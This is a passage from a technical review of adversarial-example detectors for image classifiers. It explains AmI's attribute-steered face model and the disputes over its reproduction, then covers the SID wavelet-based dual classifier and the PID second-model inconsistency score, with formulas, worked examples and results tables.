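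This is good evidence that the witnesses carry information about the eyes, nose and mouth. But it measures whether an attribute is present, and Tao and colleagues reject presence as a basis for recognising people. It also doesn't test whether witnesses stay stable under attack. Extraction uses only natural noses and faces, so an adversarial perturbation may still change a witness's value even when the nose looks the same.

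### Building the attribute-steered model

The enhanced network, which Tao and colleagues call the attribute-steered model, needs no further training. It uses VGG-Face's parameters and adjusts the neurons' values layer by layer as an image passes through.

Weakening applies to non-witnesses whose value v is above μ, the mean value of the witnesses in the same layer:

v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(α·σ)) · v

Here σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values and α is 100. The further a non-witness's value is above the witness mean, the more it is reduced.

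Strengthening applies to every witness:

v′ = ε·v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(β·σ))) · v

In this formula, min is the lowest witness value, ε is 1.15 and β is 60. Each witness grows by at least 15%, and the second term adds more for witnesses that are already high, bringing the total to at most 2.15 times the original value.

Suppose a witness is three standard deviations above the minimum. The second term is 1 − e^(−3/60), or about 0.05, so AmI multiplies the value by about 1.20. A non-witness three standard deviations above the witness mean is multiplied by e^(−3/100), or about 0.97. The adjustments become substantial only for very high values:

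| Standard deviations above the minimum (witness) or the witness mean (non-witness) | Witness multiplied by | Non-witness multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.37 |

Each layer passes its adjusted values to the next, so small changes can add up over the whole network.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, quote the released code, where the multiplier for a witness is 2.15 − e^(−x/60). This matches the formula if x is the number of standard deviations above the minimum. They also point out that Tao and colleagues never define β. Tao and colleagues chose β and ε using 100 normal images excluded from the tests. Choosing settings without adversarial examples is an advantage in principle, but normal images alone can't identify the best values, because the settings that cause the fewest false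 alarms barely change the network, and a barely changed network would detect almost nothing.

AmI also changes the pooling layers, which shrink the network's internal maps of an image. In the third pooling layer, each neuron produces a map of 28×28 values. For non-witnesses, AmI cuts two rows or columns from every edge, leaving 24×24, and stretches the result back to 28×28 by interpolation. This enlarges the centre of the map by about 17% and blurs it slightly. The change works rather like feature squeezing inside the network, and Tao and colleagues expect it to disrupt the fine patterns that attacks use while leaving predictions based on attributes intact.

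AmI decides whether to flag an image by comparing only the two predicted identities. It has no inconsistency score, so an operator can't raise a threshold to get fewer false alarms. The operator can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed attacks only by changing the strengthening and weakening settings.

### Detection on VGG-Face

Tao and colleagues tested seven attacks, with 100 adversarial examples for each. Two of the attacks are visible. One adds a patch to the picture, and the other adds patterned glasses. They tried two choices of wrong identity for each targeted attack, so most rows in the table contain two numbers.

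| Attack | AmI | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97%, 98% | 77%, 71% |
| Glasses | 85%, 85% | 73%, 58% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91%, 95% | 68%, 65% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 99%, 99% | 60%, 50% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 97%, 100% | 42%, 37% |
| FGSM (untargeted) | 91% | 36% |
| BIM (untargeted) | 90% | 20% |

The average detection rate was 94% for AmI and 55% for feature squeezing. AmI did worst on the glasses attack, as expected if the hypothesis is right, because glasses alter the area around the eyes and so interfere directly with attributes that AmI assumes are unchanged.

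AmI also raised fewer false alarms. Its false positive rate was 9.91% on the VGG Face dataset, compared with 23.32% for feature squeezing. On 1,000 images from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity photographs, the rates were 8.97% and 28.43%. Tao and colleagues suspect that squeezing removes simple features that face recognition needs.

The comparison is probably unfair to feature squeezing. Its false positive rate was 23.32%, far above the 5% that Xu and colleagues aimed for, so the threshold was probably a poor fit for these faces. Tao and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. A better threshold would have reduced the false alarms but also lowered the detection rate, so AmI's lead in detection would have grown.

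A false positive rate of 9.91% is still high for practical use. A face recognition system that unlocks phones or doors would reject its rightful users about one time in ten.

The attacks in these tests targeted only VGG-Face, so the 94% is little evidence of how well AmI would work against an attacker who knows about it. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) and *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) later challenged the results on different grounds.

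### Which parts of the design matter

Tao and colleagues also tested versions of AmI with parts removed. The table gives each version's false positive rate and average detection rate across the attacks.

| Version | Average detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 94% | 9.91% |
| Witnesses from substitution alone | 95% | 20.41% |
| Witnesses from preservation alone | 90% | 30.61% |
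| Weakening only | 89% | 7.87% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 2.33% |
| Without the left eye | 92% | 18.37% |
| Without the right eye | 90% | 18.08% |
| Without the nose | 93% | 27.41% |
| Without the mouth | 91% | 20.99% |

Using both tests to find witnesses barely changes the detection rate, which is slightly higher with substitution alone. But it cuts false alarms by about half compared with substitution alone and by two thirds compared with preservation alone. Tao and colleagues explain that a single test selects too many neurons. In the six-neuron example, substitution alone would also strengthen B and C, which respond to much more than the nose. Strengthening many such neurons distorts the network enough to change its predictions for normal faces.

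Weakening alone detects 89% of adversarial examples. Adding strengthening raises this to 94% but causes about two more false alarms per hundred normal faces. Strengthening alone detects 97% to 100% of the Carlini-Wagner L2 examples but only 8% to 19% of the patches and glasses.

A reviewer found this puzzling, because if the aim is to shift the balance between witnesses and other neurons, raising one group should have much the same effect as lowering the other. But weakening can affect about 98% of the neurons, and reduces the most active ones most, while strengthening affects at most 2%. A patch can make many non-witnesses highly active, and strengthening leaves them unchanged. The weakening-only version also includes the trimming and stretching of the pooling layers, which Tao and colleagues did not test separately, so some of its advantage may come from that step.

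Leaving out an attribute has little effect on detection, but the false positive rate rises from 9.91% to about 18% without either eye and to 27.41% without the nose. When AmI leaves out the nose, it no longer strengthens neurons that serve only as nose witnesses and may weaken them instead. The copy then loses information that it needs to recognise normal faces. AmI therefore depends on a reasonably complete list of attributes, although Tao and colleagues take the small effect on detection as a sign that it is robust to the choice of attributes. Attributes missing from the full list may account for some of the remaining false alarms, but they did not try adding the ears, jaw or eyebrows.

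### Why AmI needs attributes, and what they cost

AmI needs human knowledge about faces, in the form of attributes, to select useful neurons to strengthen. A copy of VGG-Face with 300 randomly chosen neurons strengthened would also differ from the original, but there would be no reason to expect it to differ mainly on adversarial images. In the ablations, the wrong selection easily caused false alarms.

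Annotating faces takes little work because it covers four attributes on a small set of images, and the same labelled images can serve several networks. AmI requires no adversarial examples or additional training. Unlike feature squeezing, however, it needs access to the values in every layer, so it can't protect a network that its operator can only query from outside.

The method's larger limitation is that it suits few tasks. People have to agree on which parts matter, every class must have those parts, and the parts must be interchangeable between images. Faces meet all three conditions. Everybody's nose is in about the same place, and a nose from one portrait fits reasonably well on another. ImageNet's 1,000 classes have no common set of parts, so a goldfish and a teapot, for example, have no matching parts to swap. Birds fall in between. They share named parts such as bellies and heads,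 but they appear in many poses, so pasting one bird's head onto another would often produce an unrealistic image.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) was most concerned about whether the idea would extend to other tasks, because attributes that are too broad or too specific might yield no witnesses or useless ones. The reviewer suggested trying attributes of different sizes, from small edges to whole thirds of the face. The published tests remove attributes but don't vary their size.

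Another NeurIPS reviewer called the difficulty of finding witnesses for overlapping attributes a major weakness. The eyes, nose and mouth occupy separate areas, but glasses overlap the eyes and a beard surrounds the mouth, so it is difficult to swap a beard without changing the mouth or jaw. Overlap could also cause the extraction to select the wrong neurons. A thicker beard changes the colour of the lower face, so the beard test might select neurons that respond to colour rather than to beards.

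Tao and colleagues reply in the published paper that some of their adversarial examples show people with glasses or beards, and that AmI detected these even though it had no witnesses for either attribute. This answers a narrower question than the reviewer's, because it shows that AmI can work on bearded people but doesn't show whether anyone could find witnesses for a beard. The paper also gives no separate false positive rate for people with glasses or beards, who might be more likely to trigger false alarms if VGG-Face uses those features to recognise them.

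Automatic labelling could reduce the human work. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) presents a method that describes in words what the inputs activating a neuron have in common. It then checks the description by comparing the neuron's responses to examples of the concept and to closely related concepts. Someone applying this to AmI could search for neurons described as responding to noses and skip the image editing. They would still have to decide which concepts a face recogniser should use, and would need a replacement for the preservation test, which kept AmI's false alarms down.

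### The cost of the second pass

AmI takes two forward passes for each photograph, one through VGG-Face and one through the attribute-steered model. The passes can run in parallel, but they can't share early-layer computation because the adjustments begin in the first layer. They can use the same stored parameters, so AmI needs little extra storage. Tao and colleagues' released code applies the weakening and strengthening at run time, separately for each input.

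The adjustments should add little arithmetic. In each layer, AmI computes the mean, minimum and standard deviation of a few witnesses, then multiplies each affected value by a factor that requires one exponential. By comparison, a single output value in the first layer of VGG-Face's fourth block is the sum of 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 products. An efficient implementation would therefore need only slightly more computation than two ordinary passes, or about half as much as feature squeezing with three filters. Code that interrupts the network after every layer to change its values could be much slower. Tao and colleagues report no running times.

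## AmI retested: one setting, false alarms and a disputed result

In 2019, Carlini found that AmI detected none of the untargeted adversarial examples in a test where the attack was not designed to evade the detector. Tao and colleagues had reported a detection rate of about 90%. Carlini built his test on their released code, so a faulty reimplementation probably doesn't explain the conflict.

Carlini also complained that the AmI paper has no threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. One for AmI might describe an attacker who can see VGG-Face but not the enhanced copy, will settle for any wrong identity, and can change each pixel by at most 1% of the full brightness range. Without a threat model, it's hard to say which test results would count against the method. Tao and colleagues told Carlini privately that they had intended a limit of 0.01 per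 pixel, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. Carlini notes that this limit is not in the paper and is a third of the one used in almost all other work, but his examples stayed within it.

None of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Tao and colleagues' paper asked for a threat model or a test against an attacker who knew about the detector. One reviewer wrote that they had lowered their confidence score because they were not an expert on adversarial methods.

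The main reply to Carlini came from researchers who had not worked on AmI. In a 2023 evaluation, Qian Ma (not the Shiqing Ma who co-wrote the AmI paper) and colleagues argued that AmI depends heavily on its settings, and that it can still detect Carlini's attack with a different value of β. This setting controls how quickly AmI's strengthening of a witness neuron grows with the neuron's value. Two of the researchers, Ma and Ye, revised the work in 2025.

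### Reproducing the patch results

With the published value, β = 60, the reproduction detected 19% of patch examples for one choice of wrong identity and 40% for the other. Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. The reproduction used 100 patch examples, so chance could plausibly shift its rates by about ten percentage points, which is too little to explain gaps of 78 and 58 points.

Ma and colleagues could match the published detection rates only by choosing a different β for each attack, ranging from 8 to 19. An operator has to fix β before knowing which attack will arrive, so couldn't do the same. The operator could run several enhanced copies with different values, but each copy would add a forward pass and its own false alarms. Tuning β on known attacks also gives up the advantage of choosing settings from normal images alone.

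A lower β strengthens witnesses more. The table shows the results of AmI's formula for witnesses at three heights above the lowest witness value in their layer.

| β | 1 standard deviation above the minimum | 3 standard deviations | 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (published) | × 1.17 | × 1.20 | × 1.30 |
| 19 | × 1.20 | × 1.30 | × 1.56 |
| 8 | × 1.27 | × 1.46 | × 1.86 |
| 5 | × 1.33 | × 1.60 | × 2.01 |

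The differences look modest in a single layer but can accumulate across layers. Suppose a signal passes through witnesses in five successive layers and is three standard deviations above the minimum in each. The five multiplications enlarge it about 2.5 times at β = 60 and about 10.5 times at β = 5. This exaggerates the typical effect, because most signals also pass through neurons that aren't witnesses, but it shows how the choice of β can turn a mild adjustment of the network into a large one.

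A network very different from VGG-Face will disagree with it more often on every kind of image. Lowering β can therefore easily raise the detection rate to 97%, but this shows little unless the false positive rate at the same β stays low.

### A likely cause other than β

β may not explain the failed reproduction. It affects only the strengthening of witnesses, not the weakening of other neurons. When Tao and colleagues switched strengthening off, the system still detected 94% and 97% of the patches. If the weakening step had worked the same way in the reproduction, detection should have been high at almost any mild setting of β.

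| System | Patches detected (two target choices) | Correct identifications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full AmI, as published | 97%, 98% | 9.91% |
| Weakening only, as published | 94%, 97% | 7.87% |
| Strengthening only, as published | 8%, 19% | 2.33% |
| Reproduction at β = 60 | 19%, 40% | 0.24% |

The reproduction looks much more like AmI without weakening than like the full system. The last column also supports this, although its bottom figure comes from a separate count by Ma and Ye and the inputs may not be comparable. An enhanced copy that disagrees with VGG-Face on only 0.24% of correctly identified inputs is barely different from the original network.

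This pattern could arise if the weakening step, or the trimming and stretching of the pooling layers that goes with it, did not take effect. It could also arise if the reproduction used different witnesses or prepared the images differently. Running the weakening step alone on the same patches would help to tell these explanations apart. If it detected far fewer than 94%, β would not be the main problem, and lowering β would be compensating for a fault elsewhere.

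### Five possible outcomes

Ma and Ye sort the results into five possible outcomes by comparing the true identity, VGG-Face's prediction and the enhanced copy's prediction. In the table, A is the person in the photograph, and B and C are two other people.

| True identity | VGG-Face | Enhanced copy | AmI's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | accept | correct answer accepted |
| A | A | B | flag | false alarm |
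| A | B | A | flag | error caught, and the copy has the right answer |
| A | B | C | flag | error caught, but both answers are wrong |
| A | B | B | accept | error missed |

The detection rate is the share of VGG-Face's wrong answers with which the enhanced copy disagrees, whether or not the copy is right, so it depends only on the last three rows. False alarms depend only on the first two rows. A change to the copy can therefore improve the detection rate while causing enough false alarms to ruin the detector, and nobody would notice without counting both groups of rows.

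AmI doesn't have the information in the first column, so when VGG-Face outputs A and the copy outputs B, it can't determine whether the copy has recovered from an attack or made a mistake on a normal photograph. It also can't replace VGG-Face's output with the copy's, because the copy is wrong in two of the three outcomes that lead to a flag.

VGG-Face also misidentifies some unaltered photographs. These errors are counted in the same rows as successful attacks, so the rows measure attack detection only if their inputs are known to be adversarial.

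### The setting that detects everything

The reply to Carlini is that β = 5 restores detection to 100%. Ma and Ye's own counts show what that costs.

| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that VGG-Face identified correctly | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Of these, flagged by AmI | 10 (0.24%) | 4,948 (92%) |
| Inputs that VGG-Face got wrong | 13 | 1,320 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI rejected about 92% of the inputs that VGG-Face had identified correctly. This equals the usual false positive rate only if all those inputs were unaltered, but each rejection discarded a correct answer either way. Flagging every photograph would also detect 100% of attacks, and AmI at β = 5 isn't much more selective than that.

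The 100% detection rate comes from only four images. Even if AmI's true detection rate were 50%, it would catch all four about 6% of the time. A detector that ignored its input and flagged 92% of images at random would catch all four about 71% of the time (0.92⁴). The result is therefore almost no evidence that the enhanced copy with β = 5 can tell adversarial faces from normal ones.

The two columns differ in more than β. Changing β affects only the enhanced copy, so the same inputs should give the same number of correct and incorrect VGG-Face answers at either setting. But VGG-Face got 0.3% of the inputs wrong in one run and about 20% in the other, and the totals differ by 2,441. The two runs must have differed in their inputs or in some other part of the set-up. Dividing the two false-alarm percentages gives a ratio of almost 400, but this does not measure the effect of lowering β from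 60 to 5.

The 92% doesn't depend on that comparison, however, because it comes entirely from the β = 5 run. Testing on the normal images that Tao and colleagues used to choose β would also have ruled out this setting, because a version that rejects nine correct answers in ten would have failed on the first few. It is unclear whether any value from 8 to 19 would have passed. A single value would have to detect all seven attacks at a tolerable false positive rate, and choosing β separately for each attack doesn't show that one exists.

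### Operating systems and frameworks

Ma and Ye also report that AmI's performance depends on the operating system and on the deep learning framework, the software library that runs the network. Tao and colleagues originally wrote AmI's code for the Caffe framework and later added a version for PyTorch, which is now far more common. If switching frameworks changed a detector's answers, an operator would have to repeat all the testing after every software change.

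The only evidence for this is a handful of individual cases. Four cases that Ma and colleagues attributed to Caffe on Windows in 2023 appear to be the same four that Ma and Ye attributed to Caffe on Linux in 2025. If they are the same, one of the labels is wrong, and these cases can't support any conclusion about the effect of the operating system.

Differences in arithmetic between frameworks are also usually too small to change a network's answer. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier from PyTorch to other software and gave every version the same inputs. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision matched the original's top answer on every input, across 7,854 images for the image classifiers and 1,938 sentences for the text classifier. Reducing the numbers to 8 bits did change some answers. In the four 8-bit image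 conversions that kept accuracy almost the same, 2.4% to 4.1% of the top answers changed, mostly on inputs where the original network's leading answers were nearly tied.

That last detail matters for adversarial examples because a Carlini-Wagner attack can leave an image only just across a decision boundary, where a tiny numerical difference is more likely to change the answer than on an ordinary photograph. AmI also resizes the network's internal maps by interpolation, which none of Rane's conversions had to reproduce, and two libraries may interpolate slightly differently. Changing the framework could therefore affect a few borderline cases, but Rane's results make it unlikely that differences in arithmetic alone would change AmI's detection rate by tens of percentage points.

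Mistakes in converting a network from one framework to another can have much larger effects. *Fault Localization for Framework Conversions of Image Recognition Models* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) converted three image-recognition networks between four frameworks and found numerous crashes and differences in output labels of up to 100%. If AmI's Caffe and PyTorch versions do perform differently, the cause is more likely to be a conversion error, a difference in image preparation or a difference between the two programs than the frameworks themselves. An operator would still be affected, but could fix the problem once and check the fix by comparing the two versions layer by layer on the same image.

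### What each side has shown

Carlini's result is the most damaging of these findings for anyone considering AmI for security. It shows that the released version does not stop untargeted attacks, even when they stay within the small limit Tao and colleagues had in mind and are not designed around the detector. The result doesn't cover patches, glasses or attacks aimed at a particular identity, so AmI might still be useful against some of these.

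Ma and Ye have shown that the published value of β doesn't reliably give the published detection rates, which is useful for anyone using the released code to know. Their case that changing β would fix AmI is much weaker, because the only setting they offer against Carlini's attack rejects nearly everyone. They also haven't shown that Tao and colleagues' original measurements were wrong, since a fault in the reproduction's weakening step would explain the low patch results at least as well as β does.

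A small experiment could settle much of this disagreement. The code from Tao and colleagues includes all seven of their attacks but no advice on choosing β. Someone could choose one β using normal faces, run the seven attacks and Carlini's with that setting, and count false alarms on a separate set of unaltered photographs. Repeating the experiment with weakening alone would show whether that step works as published.

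## SID: training a second classifier with a shifted decision boundary

Unlike AmI, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), which Tian et al. published in 2021, does not need people to name and mark attributes. It compares the original classifier with a second network, the dual classifier, which is trained on the same task using a transformed copy of each image. A small third network uses the scores of both classifiers to determine whether to flag the input. The operator instead has to train the dual classifier and supply adversarial examples for training the small network.

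### Curved parts of the boundary

Tian et al. build on work by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues on the shape of decision boundaries. Near a normal image, the boundary is flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Attacks tend to move the image toward the curved parts, because the smallest change that crosses the boundary usually lies there.

Suppose a classifier's decision boundary is 5 units from an image in most directions, but a bulge brings it within 1 unit in one direction. An attack that moves the image 1.1 units towards the bulge changes its label. Suppose a second classifier has the same boundary, except that its bulge is flatter and stops 2 units from the image. The second classifier still gives the altered image its original label, so the two classifiers disagree. They agree on the unaltered image, which is on the same side of both boundaries.

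The ideal dual classifier G would therefore match the protected network F on normal images and differ from it on adversarial ones. Tian et al. express this as minimising the largest value of ‖F(x) − G(x)‖² over all normal images x, while keeping ‖F(x̂) − G(x̂)‖² at or above some value ξ for every adversarial image x̂. F(x) and G(x) are vectors of logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities.

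Training G directly on this goal would easily cause overfitting. G would disagree with F on the adversarial examples used in training but not on others. Tian et al. instead train G separately as a classifier on a different kind of input. They reason that networks trained on the same kind of input tend to develop similar boundaries, including the curved parts, so changing the input should move those parts.

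### The wavelet layer

The dual classifier begins with a wavelet transform, which separates an image's coarse content from its fine detail. The simplest wavelet turns each 2×2 block of pixels into four numbers. Take a block with brightness values of 0.9 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.2 in the bottom row:

- The average is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.50.
- The left-right difference is (0.9 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2)/4 = 0.15.
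- The top-bottom difference is (0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2)/4 = 0.20.
- The diagonal difference is (0.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.05.

These four numbers still determine all four pixels, but SID then replaces them with a single number, their weighted sum, which loses information. With weights of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the block becomes 0.50 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.65.

If an attacker raises the top right pixel by 0.05 and lowers the bottom left one by 0.05, the result is still exactly 0.65, so the change reaches the protected network but not the dual classifier. Other changes do reach the dual classifier. For example, raising the top left pixel by 0.05 moves the result to 0.675.

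The dual classifier learns the four weights during training. Tian et al. used a longer wavelet called sym17, which combines more pixels at a time. After the wavelet layer, the dual classifier has the same design as the protected network, apart from its input size.

They chose a transform that is linear, to preserve the flat parts of the boundary, and that reduces the number of dimensions, to distort the curved parts. This reasoning is intuitive, and the training doesn't reward the dual classifier for moving the curved parts. To check whether those parts move anyway, they trained a dual classifier for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and tracked both halves of the optimisation problem on 500 test images and their DeepFool versions. The value fell to 5.95 for normal images and was 7.11 for adversarial images.

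The gap didn't hold for every image in the main tests, where SID's AUC for DeepFool on VGG and CIFAR-10 was 98.32%. If the values above were worst cases, as a literal reading suggests, a threshold of 6.5 would separate the two groups perfectly.

### What the theorems prove

Tian et al. also prove two theorems about simplified classifiers. Both assume that the images in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that ‖F(x) − G(x)‖² is at most δ for every normal image. In the first theorem F is affine, meaning that each class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. For any t > 0, an adversarial image then satisfies

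P(‖F(x̂) − G(x̂)‖² ≥ δ + t) ≥ B(t).

The bound B(t) depends on the size of the perturbation, the statistics of each class and the matrix

M = Σ⁻¹ − Hᵀ(HΣHᵀ)⁻¹H,

where Σ is the covariance of the images and H is the wavelet layer. M reflects what H throws away. If H were invertible, the second term would equal Σ⁻¹, M would be zero and the bound would vanish. This is why the layer has to reduce the number of dimensions.

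On artificial data with ten classes and 256 dimensions, the bound was above 0.95 at t = 0.6δ. So if the two classifiers never differed by more than 1 on normal images, they would differ by 1.6 or more on at least 95% of adversarial images. The second theorem gives a similar bound for quadratic classifiers, whose boundaries can curve.

These results support the wavelet layer better than they support the explanation about curvature. The first theorem proves that a gap exists for an affine classifier, whose boundaries are flat, so the gap comes from the information that H discards rather than from moving curved parts of the boundary. Neither theorem covers deep networks, and both assume that the dual classifier stays close to the protected network on every normal image, which training has to achieve.

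The bound also rises with the size of the perturbation. The bulge example suggests the opposite, since an attack that moves the image 3 units crosses both boundaries. On CIFAR-10, SID's AUC was higher for large perturbations than for small ones, in line with the theorems. It rose from 97.17% to 99.81% for BIM and from 87.93% to 96.13% for FGSM. This is probably because SID uses the classifiers' scores as well as their labels. A large perturbation may push both classifiers to the same wrong label but leave their scores far apart.

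### Teaching the detector with adversarial examples

The detector's input is the vector S(x) = F(x) − G(x), which has one entry per class. If the logits are F(x) = (6, 1, 0) and G(x) = (2, 5, 0), the vector is (4, −4, 0). SID passes this whole vector, rather than a single distance, to a network with two fully connected layers.

This network sorts inputs into three categories: adversarial examples, normal inputs on which the two classifiers agree, and normal inputs on which they disagree. At run time, SID accepts inputs in either normal category. The separate category for disagreements lets the detector learn to recognize the dual classifier's ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't have to flag them all.

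For each training batch, Tian et al. take normal images that the protected network classifies correctly and make adversarial copies of them, along with copies that have random noise of the same magnitude as the attack. The noisy copies are labelled normal, which stops the detector from flagging images just because they are noisy. But the detector never trains on normal images that the protected network gets wrong and the dual classifier gets right. Such images will turn up in use and may well cause false alarms.

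### The original results

Tian et al. tested SID on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a ResNet34 and a VGG19 as protected networks. They compared it with feature squeezing and two detectors that examine a network's internal activity, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the Mahalanobis detector. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes both. LID estimates the dimension of the space around an input, on the assumption that this dimension differs for adversarial examples. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's internal activity and measures how far an input lies from the closest distribution.

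The table shows each detector's AUC averaged over the four combinations of network and dataset.

| Attack | SID | Mahalanobis | LID | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.1% | 92.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| BIM | 98.6% | 92.2% | 85.9% | 89.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.2% | 86.3% | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| FGSM | 91.9% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 82.5% |

SID had the highest AUC in all twelve tests with DeepFool, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, but both Mahalanobis and LID beat it in all four FGSM tests. Tian et al. attribute the FGSM results to large perturbations, which distort the image so much that the attacks arguably don't count as successful. With a ResNet on SVHN, SID led on small FGSM perturbations and fell behind as the perturbations grew.

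In these tests, SID was trained on the same attack it then had to detect. Feature squeezing had no such training, so its lower scores partly reflect a harder task.

Tian et al. also ran an adaptive attack that tried to raise the errors of the protected network and the detector together. SID's AUC fell by at most 2.66 percentage points. Such a small drop can mean that the attack was weak, and a later test suggests that it was. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports an adaptive evaluation in which SID did worse than guessing.

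### Attacks missing from the training data

A detector trained on adversarial examples may learn patterns specific to one attack. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) notes that some detectors are trained without such examples, to generalise better and save computation.

Tian et al. expected SID to generalise well because good attacks should all end up in the same curved regions, and their tests supported this. When they trained SID on one of the four attacks and tested it on another, its AUC on CIFAR-10 averaged 94.6%, only about two points below its average when the attacks matched. Mahalanobis and LID averaged 88.1% and 80.8%.

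The comparison with Mahalanobis and LID is less reliable than it looks. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with detectors trained and tested on FGSM, Mahalanobis scored 99.89% in the main results but 83.21% in the generalisation test. LID fell from 96.54% to 76.54%, while SID barely changed, so SID compares much better with both in the generalisation test. Different perturbation sizes might explain the drops.

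In *AED-PADA*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a harder test. They trained SID on one older attack at a time, with pixel changes of at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps, and tested it on seven newer attacks. On CIFAR-10, SID's average accuracy at telling normal from adversarial images was 76.0% with a ResNet-18 and 74.5% with a VGG-16, where guessing gives about 50%. LID did better on both networks, at 84.4% and 81.4%, which reverses the original ranking.

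SID's accuracy differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. With the ResNet-18, it was 87.3% on the TI-FGSM attack and 53.7% on SSA. On a third attack, ILA-DA, it was 61.0% on CIFAR-10 and 92.2% on SVHN. An operator therefore can't assume that good results on known attacks, or on another dataset, will carry over to a new attack.

More varied training data didn't fix this. Peng and colleagues trained SID on several attacks chosen to be as different as possible, and its averages were 76.7% and 74.4%, almost the same as before. However, this version had fewer examples of each attack.

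SID's training examples also need to target the protected network. In the 2025 retest by Han and colleagues, SID's average AUC fell from 87.58% to 82.12% when the examples targeted a VGG16 instead of the protected VGG19. If the protected network is adversarially trained, examples that fool it become scarce. PGD with a limit of 1/255 fooled the team's normally trained VGG19 on 38.21% of images but their adversarially trained one on only 4.92%. At the lower rate, 10,000 attempts would yield about 490 usable examples.

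### Why training is expensive on ImageNet

Han and colleagues tested SID on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, because training the dual classifier on such a large dataset takes too much computation. The original tests of SID also left out ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, usually processed at 224×224 pixels, compared with 50,000 images at 32×32 for CIFAR-10. One pass through ImageNet's training data therefore involves more than a thousand times as many pixels.

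Downloading a pretrained ImageNet classifier wouldn't avoid this training, because it is made for ordinary images and the dual classifier has to work on the output of the wavelet layer. The operator also has to generate adversarial examples for the detector, which is fast with FGSM but slow with Carlini-Wagner. The work is still feasible for some groups. Peng and colleagues included SID in a comparison that extends to ImageNet, and they set aside 20,000 normal images for training the detectors.

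## PID: asking a separately trained model

PID (Prediction Inconsistency Detector), which Han and colleagues published in June 2025, gets its second prediction from another complete classifier. Like SID, it relies on a second, different decision boundary, but it needs no wavelet layer, adversarial examples or trained detector. The operator only needs another model that assigns the same labels.

The protected network f gives an image x a label y. The second model g processes the same image and returns a prediction vector. PID takes the probability g_y(x) that g gives to y and computes the inconsistency score 1 − g_y(x).

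Suppose the protected network labels an image "airplane". If the second model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03. If it gives "airplane" 0.04, the score is 0.96, whether its own answer is the correct "dog" or a wrong "ship". An attack that partly fools the second model, raising its probability for "airplane" to 0.55, may still be detectable because the score of 0.45 is well above that of a typical normal image.

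PID uses only the protected network's label, so it also works with an online classifier that returns nothing else.

The basic idea dates back to at least 2018. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) passed the prediction vectors of two separately trained networks to a small classifier, trained on adversarial examples to recognise suspicious combinations. Using two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, this method had an AUC of 91% to 93% for four gradient-based attacks. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) instead paired a classifier with a triplet network, which learns to place similar images close together, because models trained so differently should share fewer errors. PID has a simpler score than the first method and a much larger second model than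 either.

### Why the simplest score works best

Han and colleagues tried four scores on CIFAR-10, with a VGG19 as the protected network and a vision transformer as the second model. The table shows the average AUC over ten attack settings.

| Score | VGG19, normally trained | VGG19, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − g_y(x) | 99.29% | 99.30% |
| f_y(x) − g_y(x) | 98.58% | 96.74% |
| L1 distance over the protected network's top three classes | 98.75% | 77.76% |
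| L1 distance over all classes | 98.96% | 78.94% |

The choice of score hardly matters with the normally trained network, but both L1 distances do badly with the adversarially trained one, again because adversarial training makes networks less overconfident. Grabinski, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) found this even on unaltered images in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. Such a network may label a normal image correctly with a probability of only 0.40, while the second model gives the same label 0.98. The L1 distance counts this difference in confidence as a disagreement.

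Here are two made-up images with three possible classes. The protected network picks the first class for the normal image and the second for the adversarial one.

| | Protected network | Second model | 1 − g_y | f_y − g_y | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | −0.58 | 1.16 |
| Adversarial image | (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

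The L1 distance is larger for the normal image, so it ranks the two images in the wrong order. The score f_y − g_y ranks them correctly because it is signed, and it is negative when the protected network is correct but has low confidence. PID's score does not use the protected network's confidence.

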